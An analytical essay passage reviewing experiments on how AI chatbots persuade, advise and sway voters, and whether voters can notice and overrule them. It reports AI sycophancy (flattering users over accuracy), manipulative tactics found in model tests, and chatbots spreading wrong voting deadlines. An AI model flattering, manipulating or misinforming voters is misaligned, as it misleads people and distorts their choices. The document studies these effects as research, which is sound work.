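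Advance notice helps only if the voter reads it. If silence counts as consent, a busy voter still ends up deferring to the proxy, although the records are better. If the proxy has to wait for her approval, it is only making recommendations again. But a chatbot can also have a mandate when it only recommends and she marks the ballot herself. It could write down her priorities before discussing the ballot, show which of them led to each recommendation, and keep the record for her to check.

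## Does advice that nobody has to follow change votes?

Mandates and audits for chatbots would matter little if voters mostly ignored what chatbots tell them. Researchers can test whether they do by randomly choosing which voters get the advice and comparing them with voters who don't. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the advice or from chance. But in several of the best-known experiments, the researchers had instructed the AI to push voters toward a particular side, so those experiments don't test advice.

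Researchers could use two kinds of experiment to test how chatbots affect the vote on the bus loan. In a *persuasion experiment*, they instruct a chatbot to argue for yes and count how many more people support the loan afterwards than in a comparison group. This measures what a campaign could do with a chatbot. In an *advice experiment*, they let voters ask a chatbot for help and leave it to answer as it normally would, to measure how an evening with ChatGPT like Adam Johnson's may have affected his vote.

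Advice experiments are harder to interpret. If a chatbot recommends yes to 500 voters and no to 500 others, and they all follow the advice, the number of yes votes could stay the same. Researchers who looked only at the total would conclude that the advice had no effect. They need to know what the chatbot told each person to see its effect.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Chatbots that argue for one side can move opinion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a short conversation with an AI that advocated one of the two leading candidates. Three experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. A fourth used a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.

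Chatbots that argued for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters toward him, and those that argued for Harris moved Trump's voters toward her, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The fading may not matter much in an election, because people who talk to a chatbot on the last weekend vote within a few days.

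Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning may have put them on guard, in which case a chatbot that seemed neutral could have persuaded them more. The effects could also be smaller outside the study, because participants had agreed to sit through the argument and people at home can close the chat.

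*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. These are relative figures, so a conversation that shifted opinion by 10 points before the most effective training would shift it by about 15 afterward. Making the model bigger or adapting its arguments to the individual mattered less. Personal tailoring therefore looks less worrying than critics suggest, at least when the chatbot is arguing a case.

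The successful methods worked by getting the models to use more information, but they also made the models less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that has to keep producing factual claims may run out of true ones.

AI might change the opinions people report to researchers without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether it also changes their actions. In two studies with 14,779 UK adults, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade people to act on one of eight causes. People could sign a real petition with their name and email address, or give money to the organisation behind it. The conversations had sizeable effects on these actions. Signing a petition is easier to influence than voting because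 people can sign on the spot, whereas they vote later and in private.

Hackenburg and others then compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The experts had strong incentives to win, and elite debaters also got coaching on the AI that had beaten them. The AI was still more persuasive.

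A persuasive chatbot could therefore help a campaign a lot. But nobody had told ChatGPT to win a vote for Senator Capito when it answered Adam Johnson, and these experiments can't show how much its answer influenced him.

### A helpful chatbot with a slant

A chatbot can also be politically biased while it helps with another task. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested the effect of such bias in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They randomly assigned Republicans and Democrats a model with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no bias, without telling them about any bias. Participants used the model while forming opinions on political topics and dividing up a budget. The biased models influenced what people decided.

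The comparison group talked to a neutral model about the same tasks, so the difference between the groups comes from the slant and not from talking to an AI. However, the researchers slanted the model on purpose, and a commercial chatbot's accidental slant may be much weaker. They also asked for opinions right after the conversation, so the result doesn't show how long the influence lasts.

In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered US voters discussed politics for five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers asked the models to take part in political discussion but didn't tell them to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between Joe Biden and Trump according to how they leaned. On average, they leaned further toward Biden afterwards.

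That is closer to an ordinary conversation, but the study had no control group. Everyone talked to a model, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed just from being asked the same question twice. Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about. Participants also had to discuss politics, whereas a voter who asks Claude about the county coroner has chosen the subject herself. Both studies date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a close replication with current models.

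### Chatbots meant to inform

Of the chatbots tested, neutral ones give advice closest to what voters ask for. A randomised test of Stanford's AI voter guide, which is built on Ballotpedia's data, included 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred, which is a fair comparison because they would have done that anyway. People with the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party, and their policy views more closely matched those of their chosen candidates.

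The match may be closer because the voter learned which candidate serves her aims, or because she picked a candidate and then adjusted her views to fit. Determining which happened requires a record of her policy views from before the conversation.

The evidence on knowledge alone is fairly reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell. The changes were almost exactly the same size with either tool, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

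This can be true even though Hackenburg found that persuasive chatbots are less accurate, because a chatbot may add some false statements and still leave people better informed on the claims in the test. A test of true and false claims also can't detect a slanted selection of facts. A chatbot that talked only about debt would make voters better informed about the bus loan while drawing their attention away from jobs. The Institute notes that it tested only one country, a handful of models and short sessions.

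In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) also measured votes. Before the November 2024 election, they randomly gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered from that guide. Each participant considered one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for drug and theft crimes. Chatbot users got 89% of the harder quiz questions right, compared with 76% for guide users, and were about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. A week later, without either source, the two groups scored the same.

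Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but their study was too small to rule out an effect on votes. They estimate that the chatbot raised the yes vote by 1 point on the minimum wage, 8.6 points on rent control and 9 points on criminal penalties. Each estimate is based on fewer than 270 people, partly because over a third of the sample had dropped out. For criminal penalties, the data are reasonably compatible with effects from about −3 to +21 points, a range that includes both no effect and a swing large enough to decide almost any referendum.

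How people used BallotBot also limits the comparison with advice. In about a third of their messages, they pasted in a quiz question, which is more like taking an open-book exam than asking for help as a voter. But when participants could look up something they had said mattered to their own vote, those with the chatbot spent 80% longer on it than those with the guide.

*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a chatbot version of the voting advice application. In three experiments with young adults, the chatbot answered questions using official party documents. Participants learned where parties stood, but the effects on vote preferences and opinions of the parties were weaker. Neutral chatbots may teach people a good deal without changing many votes, or the experiments may have missed changes they weren't designed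 to detect. Research on the older questionnaires gives reason to consider the second possibility.

### Why older experiments found so little

More than half of voters used a voting advice application before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz, which combined 22 studies of over 70,000 users in nine countries. They concluded that the tools raised turnout significantly, affected votes and modestly improved knowledge.

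However, the results depend heavily on the type of study. Surveys that compare users with non-users mostly find substantial effects, while most randomised experiments have found little or nothing. One reason for the difference is that people choose whether to use these tools. Someone who answers 30 policy questions for fun is probably interested in politics and would have voted anyway, so comparing her with non-users can overstate the questionnaire's effect.

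Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues point out in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that the experiments also had problems. Most only encouraged a random group to use the tool. In one Swiss experiment, 83% of the encouraged group used it, compared with 69% of the others, a gap of 14 percentage points. If using the tool made people 5 points more likely to vote for a party, the two groups' support for that party would differ by only 0.7 points. A study would need a huge sample to detect that difference.

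Most researchers also didn't know what advice each participant had received. They measured how many people switched parties instead, which can hide a real effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 voters would switch during a campaign without the application. The application leads 40 people who would have stayed with another party to switch to their best match, and 40 who would have left their best match to stay. The number of switchers is still 200, but the best matches have gained 80 votes. Advice can also matter when it confirms what someone already planned. *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation* cites research on the Brexit referendum in which people were more likely to act on their voting intention if the advice confirmed it.

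Germann and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems before the 2024 UK general election. They sent half of their 3,350 participants to an application called WhoGetsMyVote, which these people had to complete in order to finish the survey and get paid. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions but never saw a result. The researchers could therefore work out which party the application would have ranked first for each person in the second group, and compare people across the two groups who had the same top-ranked party.

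| Effect on the top-ranked party | Straight after use | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it feels on policy, 0–10 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it, 0–10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share choosing it at this election | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points |

The final figure, for actual votes, could easily be due to chance, but it averages two groups that responded differently. People who already had a clear intention voted as they would have without the application. Among those who didn't, the application raised the top-ranked party's share by 6.7 points, or about seven extra votes per hundred voters. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, though it was one of several.

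Britain's electoral system probably reduced the effect, because many supporters of small parties vote tactically. When Germann and colleagues counted tactical voters by the party they said they preferred, the effect across all voters rose from 1.6 to 3 points. They found no effect on turnout. The effect on party choice disappeared when they analysed their data the old way, by counting vote switchers.

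A second experiment included about 29,000 people who had found the public version of WhoGetsMyVote on their own. Some were asked about their party preferences just before they saw their result, and others just after. The top-ranked party gained about half as much as in the paid sample, possibly because ordinary users were less attentive.

These are the best available figures for the effect of requested advice on votes, but they come from a questionnaire. A chatbot might have more influence because users can ask it to explain and can raise objections, or less because users who doubt its answer have no ranking to check. The undecided voters are the most relevant group, since people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for have often not made up their minds.

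### New facts or new wants

Advice can change how someone votes without changing what they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles voter named Taylor who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. If she followed the advice, Claude may have decided her vote, but her aim didn't change. Whether Claude was right is a separate question. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced.

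Most effects in advice experiments look like hers. When people score better on a quiz, they have plainly learned something. In the UK experiment, how close people felt to the top-ranked party changed about twice as much as their likelihood of voting for it. That is what one would expect if people learned which party agreed with them and then weighed this against other things, such as its leader or its chances of winning. Party preferences did change, but people usually support a party as a means to the policies they want.

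Even so, the UK experiment can't exclude preference shaping. The application's 25 statements might have made issues seem important that people had hardly thought about. The comparison group responded to the same statements, so any such effect would have cancelled out, and the experiment measured only the effect of seeing the result. With a chatbot, much of the critics' concern is about the effect of being asked about particular issues.

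In persuasion experiments, it is harder to tell whether people's beliefs changed or their wants did. A voter who warms to a candidate may have learned about his record or come to care more about crime. Attitudes to policies are just as ambiguous. One person might turn against the bus loan after learning what the interest costs, and another after being persuaded to give taxes twice as much weight. Only the second person's wants have changed, but both would give the same answer to "Do you support the loan?"

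Fisher's budget task comes closer to showing a change in priorities, because people dividing up money have to decide what matters more. But a participant might still move money to schools because the AI convinced her it would do more good there, not because she came to care more about education. The experiments establish that AI can change political attitudes, but they rarely show whether it changed what people want or what they believe. Critics who argue that AI shapes preferences would need evidence that it changed what people want.

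Advice that gets more people to the polls changes who decides rather than what anyone wants, so turnout fits neither category. So far there is more evidence that AI advice strengthens people's intention to vote than that it gets them to vote. Bad advice could also reduce turnout. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's Gemini gave November 3, 2026 as the deadline to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier. A voter who believed it could miss the deadline and end up not voting, even though her views hadn't changed.

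How often this happens is uncertain. NPR reports that in October tests by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 5.9% of the answers seven chatbots gave about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the testing used its developer interface, though the researchers say answers on the ordinary website were comparable. So the defenders' claim that advice beats a guess is weaker for deadlines than the clean result in States United's test suggested. The tests only counted wrong answers, and nobody has measured how many voters acted on such answers.

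### The elections of 2026

No published field experiment from the 2026 elections in Brazil or the United States appears to have measured how chatbot advice that voters requested affected their votes. Brazil's ban on such advice would have made an experiment like this hard to run there.

The Yale study of Senate races came closest to natural use, since it let people in 35 states question commercial chatbots as they liked. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that when people asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok gave recommendations at all regularly, in 14% of such conversations. Most chatbots therefore probably don't promote a favoured candidate to everyone who asks. But the study didn't examine how people went on to vote or assess whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

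More direct evidence may be coming. Stanford's team plans to test an assistant from the nonprofit VoteMate that works alongside a voter's actual ballot, and to compare it with other tools voters use. *CivicChats* compares three versions of a chatbot with non-chatbot sources, measuring whether people understand a ballot measure and its trade-offs, how well they justify their position, and how stable the results are. If the chatbot led people to stable positions that they could justify, that would support the view that asking for advice is an exercise of autonomy, but it wouldn't show whether a recommendation changed their vote.

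### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment on the bus loan would start months before the vote, with people who say they might ask a chatbot about it. They would report how they intend to vote, how sure they are, and how much weight they give to taxes, debt, jobs and neighbours without cars. They would also write down the question they would ask. The researchers would privately give each person's question and answers to the chatbot several times and note which side it usually recommends. As in the UK experiment, they would then know what advice the chatbot would give each participant, including those who never see any.

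Next, the researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups. The first would use its normal sources. The second would get a chatbot that gives information but no recommendation. The third would get a recommendation with reasons, and the fourth would get the same recommendation without reasons. Because the ballot is secret, the researchers would have to ask people after the vote how they voted. They would then compare how often each group voted the way the chatbot would have recommended. Several months later, they would ask people about their priorities again.

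If people followed recommendations only when they came with reasons, and their priorities stayed the same, the advice probably helped them get what they already wanted. If recommendations without reasons worked just as well, people were deferring to the chatbot. If the weight they gave to debt or jobs changed compared with the first group, and the change lasted, that would be evidence that the advice shaped their preferences. If all four groups voted alike, those who call the advice harmless would have a strong case, at least for that chatbot and that ballot.

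The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $d$ between two groups, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people, where $p$ is the share who would vote as advised without any advice. With $p$ at one half, a difference of 6.7 points, as among Britain's undecided voters, takes about 870 people per group. A difference of 1.6 points, as among all British voters, takes about 15,300, or some 61,000 in four groups. That is a lot, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more. Using each person's earlier voting intention in the analysis would reduce the number.

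The first group would be the hardest to maintain. About 17% of the comparison group in the UK experiment said they had used a voting advice application during the campaign anyway, as did 69% of the Swiss comparison group. Few people now ask chatbots how to vote, so researchers can still find enough voters for a comparison. If the habit spreads as the questionnaires did in the Netherlands, researchers will have trouble finding people whose priorities were never exposed to a chatbot.

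## Can people notice the influence and overrule it?

To make good use of her freedom to refuse a chatbot's advice, a voter has to notice when the chatbot is pushing her and overrule it when it is wrong. She also has to remain able to do both after years of asking chatbots for help.

### A slant that few people saw

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others used a writing assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested ways to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made it favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue in their posts that social media is good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45%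 of them said it was, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% found the suggestions unbalanced when they supported the participant's own view, compared with 30% when they contradicted it. About a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who didn't, thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

Many of those who denied any influence on their opinion may have been right. The share who called social media good rose by only 10 points, so most people would probably have given the same answer without the assistant. To show that people underestimate an influence, researchers have to ask them what they think they would have said without it.

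In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT, released two weeks earlier, gave contradictory answers. They showed each participant one of these answers, then asked for a verdict on a dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge. The advice influenced verdicts in both versions, and in the bridge version the majority verdict depended on which answer participants had read.

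Asked afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have reached the same verdict without advice. But the verdicts they imagined reaching alone followed the advice almost as closely as their real ones did. Because participants were randomly assigned which answer they read, these imagined verdicts would have been about the same in both groups if people had been able to subtract the advice's influence. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

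Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this in advance, but people who read closely may also be easier to influence. Ikeda (2024) ran a follow-up with 1,925 people, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, and found that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, though it didn't influence every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially hard to change. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but this was unrelated to their trust in AI, so distrusting chatbots may offer little protection.

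All these experiments used models that are now obsolete. A voter today would get better arguments from a chatbot, which could make a slant harder to spot.

### Warnings and labels

Telling people that advice comes from an AI may not weaken its influence. When Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor, it had almost the same effect on both groups. This isn't very surprising, because an "AI" label identifies the source of the advice but not which way it leans.

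Warnings about bias have had mixed results. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions with a biased AI assistant. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved toward the AI's position, and most didn't notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people both before and after the task, and "nothing helped".

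A more pointed warning did help, in a sense. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed toward the party they opposed. One of these groups also saw a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

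| Before the conversation | Average drop in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| Warning of bias toward the other party | 0.93 |
| Same warning with the photo | 0.86 |

The warning with the photo cut the effect by 28%, leaving nearly three-quarters of it. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who got this warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

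This warning may have worked because it named an opponent, or because people can argue in a conversation but not with a suggested sentence. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell. The warning also may not have helped participants, because ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus and those who resisted it kept a belief that was probably false. A voter who hears that her chatbot favours the other party will be harder to mislead about the bus loan, but also harder to correct if she is wrong about the interest.

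A useful warning would make people resist bad advice more than good advice. Published figures on which issues a chatbot tends to raise might do that, because voters would know what to look for. General suspicion lowers the influence of all of the chatbot's advice, good and bad.

### Too much trust and too little

Noticing bad advice helps only if people then reject it, and findings on whether they do seem to conflict. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, as when a pilot trusts an instrument that contradicts what he sees through the window. But studies of advice have often found that people give their own first view more weight than an adviser's, partly because they know their own reasons and can't see all of the adviser's.

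People can also go from relying on AI too much to relying on it too little. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which people followed the same advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm. But according to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people who have seen an AI make a mistake may turn to a human adviser even when the AI usually gives better advice.

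*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased in one direction. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time. Working with it still made their judgments more biased, which suggests that a consistently biased AI can influence people even when they usually overrule it.

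People are probably more likely to discount advice when they already have a view to defend. A county voter who has opposed the bus loan for months will compare the chatbot's arguments with her own, but she has nothing to compare its answer with if she has never heard of either candidate for coroner. This fits the British experiment with a voting advice application, which moved people without a clear voting intention but not those who had one. Having the final say therefore protects voters least on the parts of the ballot where they are most likely to want advice.

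But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. They evidently read the reasons, although this protects them only from slanted advice that is poorly argued.

### Oversight on paper

Governments often rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it at the wrong times. He also argued that these policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting the agencies that chose them shift blame to the human overseers. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence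 that the planned oversight works.

"AI advises, humans decide" resembles the policies Green criticises, since it includes a human safeguard without evidence that it works. But his remedy doesn't transfer to voters. A clerk's job is to make correct decisions about other people, and an agency can remove her from the process if she can't, whereas a voter has a right to her vote even if she would fail every test of oversight. Green's argument can therefore justify demands on chatbot makers, but not limits on who may decide.

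Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest asking whether the human has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest the machine's output. Voters are under less time pressure than Sorota's overworked officials, but they have weaker incentives. One vote rarely decides the outcome, so a voter gains almost nothing by spending an evening checking a chatbot's claims about the coroner.

### Following advice about one's own life

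The best figures on how often people follow a chatbot's advice concern private matters. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people. Most participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice.

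That is weaker evidence of extreme deference than it seems, because 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some of them may have tried a new recipe, and some may have said yes because it seemed the expected answer. Discussing a personal problem raised the share who said they had followed the advice by 16 points. Giving the chatbot personal details raised it further, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

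The stakes hardly changed how often people followed the advice. They reported following it more than 60% of the time even when acting on it would be hard to reverse or have serious consequences. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people may have failed to judge where AI is competent. But the advice was mostly sound. They estimate that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. Following good advice about serious problems is sensible, and the trial didn't test what people would do with bad advice.

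Right after the conversation, people who had received advice on a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. So people may keep following an adviser that does little for them. However, well-being is a broad measure, and someone might get a better job without scoring higher on it.

Some of this probably applies to voting. In the trial, ordinary people acted on a chatbot's suggestion weeks later, and marking a ballot takes much less effort than changing a diet. Bad advice about a vote is also harder to recognise afterwards than bad advice about sleep.

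Another difference points the opposite way. Party loyalties make many people argue with political advice, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but few people have comparable loyalties about sleep. The 75.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a Senate race. It may be more accurate for nonpartisan offices and technical ballot measures, where party loyalty gives voters little guidance.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

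A voter might overrule a chatbot easily at first and find it harder after years of use. The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. The researchers had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

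| What the AI could distort | The forest example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She comes to think the forest is only scrubland | The AI confirms doubtful beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgments | She cared about the forest, but the AI presses her to put economic needs first | She regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | She systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
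| Actions | The AI drafts a public comment that doesn't reflect her position | She regularly hands over significant decisions | She hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% for society and culture (probably the closest category to politics), and below 1% for software development.

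Signs of actual harm were rarer than these risks. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted. This is only weak evidence that Claude didn't shape users' preferences, because the researchers could detect such a change only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people who have adopted a new priority usually don't regret it.

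In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower where people had acted against their values, probably because they had realized this by the time they rated the conversation. A company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally make it worse for users' judgment.

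The exact rates may be off. Claude rated the conversations, and the researchers report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has four levels, so a one-level error could turn a mild case into a moderate one and change the count. The researchers also looked at each conversation in isolation. Heavy dependence on Claude went together with more disempowerment potential, but this doesn't show that dependence weakens judgment, because people in a crisis may both rely on a chatbot and judge badly.

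### Losing a skill, or never learning it

*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. It is often harmless. Sharma and colleagues note that people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost little if they have GPS. Losing the ability to research a ballot is more serious, because voters need that ability to check the chatbot's advice.

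Much of the evidence on AI and offloading is correlational. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich studied 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The tools may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use the tools more.

Experiments can separate these explanations. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom practised maths with an AI chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

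The students were learning something new, so the experiment shows that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill, not that it destroys one they already have. Among voters, Rikki Powers, who had researched earlier ballots by hand, probably still knows how, but an 18-year-old who starts with Claude may never learn. In the California test of a ballot chatbot, people who had used it did no worse than the others after it was taken away, but they had used it only once. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that there is almost no research on how repeated reliance on language models affects people's capacity to deliberate.

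### An adviser that agrees

A chatbot can also weaken judgment through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In Anthropic's data, sycophancy was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, far more common than inventing facts. Typically, users looked for confirmation of a belief, got it, and then built on that belief. *Tailored to you* cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that several models' advice was more sycophantic than advice from people online.

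There is less evidence about sycophancy in politics. Fortune (2026) reports researchers' concern that sycophancy could push people toward more extreme positions by confirming what they already think. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios, 200 of them about civic issues, and found that sycophantic feedback was among the most frequent manipulative tactics. However, another AI played the user and a third scored the conversations, so the test shows how the models behave but not whether real people would notice the tactics or be persuaded by them.

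Steering moves voters toward one side, while sycophancy makes each voter surer of the side she started on. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters lean toward the bus loan and 480 lean against it. With a candid adviser, 60 supporters would switch to no after learning that they had overestimated how many people will ride the bus, and 20 opponents would switch to yes after learning that they had overestimated the tax. The loan would fail by 520 votes to 480. If a sycophantic adviser reassures everyone instead, nobody switches and the loan passes. The adviser has kept the county from correcting a mistake without favouring either side.

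Having the final say helps little when the AI agrees with people, because they have nothing to overrule. In the experiment with the faces, people changed their answer on only 0.3% of the trials in which the AI agreed with them. Jakesch and colleagues found that people are also less likely to notice a slant they share. To protect herself, a voter would have to ask for the best case against her own view, and she is least likely to do that when the chatbot has just told her she is right.

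### Testing people with bad advice

How often people overrule a chatbot means little unless we know when it was wrong. Researchers could give voters a chatbot that makes planted mistakes on checkable yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bus loan would cost a typical household more than 500 dollars. If the chatbot is right a share $q$ of the time, and a voter overrules a share $w$ of its wrong answers and a share $r$ of its right ones, her own share of right answers is

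$$q(1-r) + (1-q)w$$

The table shows four voters with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

| Voter | Wrong answers overruled | Right answers overruled | Her own answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Suspicious of everything | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Fairly discerning | 40% | 5% | 89.5% |
| Very discerning | 40% | 2% | 92.2% |

The fairly discerning voter rejects wrong answers eight times as often as right ones, and still does slightly worse than someone who copies everything. With an adviser this good, overruling helps only if she rejects wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones. But if the chatbot gets worse and is right only 60% of the time, she gets 73% right while the copier drops to 60%. Being able to overrule an adviser slightly lowers accuracy while the adviser is good, but limits the damage when it fails.

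Researchers can test a recommendation against the voter's own standards, even when there is no correct answer to compare it with. They could ask her to write down her priorities, wait a few weeks, and then have the chatbot recommend the option that serves them worse. If she accepts it, they could ask whether she misjudged the effects or changed her priorities. To avoid tampering with a real election, they should use invented ballot measures and tell participants about the planted advice afterwards.

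Testing whether long use weakens judgment would take a year or more. Researchers would first test how well people can research an unfamiliar ballot measure and spot a slanted summary. They would then randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot for civic questions and others to use ordinary sources, and later retest everyone without AI. First-time voters should form a separate group, because they may fail to learn skills that older voters already have. If regular chatbot users did as well as the others without AI, critics would have much less reason to fear dependence. If they did worse, the voters who rely most on the chatbot would also be the least able to tell when to overrule it.

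## What happens when a whole group consults the same adviser?

A chatbot's mistake affects only one vote if one voter copies it, but if thousands copy it, the county can make the wrong decision. This can happen even if each of them votes more accurately on average than before. The mathematics behind this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the conditions under which a majority is likely to be right.

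### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose everyone in the county wants the new bus line if it will carry at least 5,000 passengers a day, and nobody wants it otherwise. The vote then has a correct answer. If $n$ voters (an odd number) each have a probability $p$ of voting correctly, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

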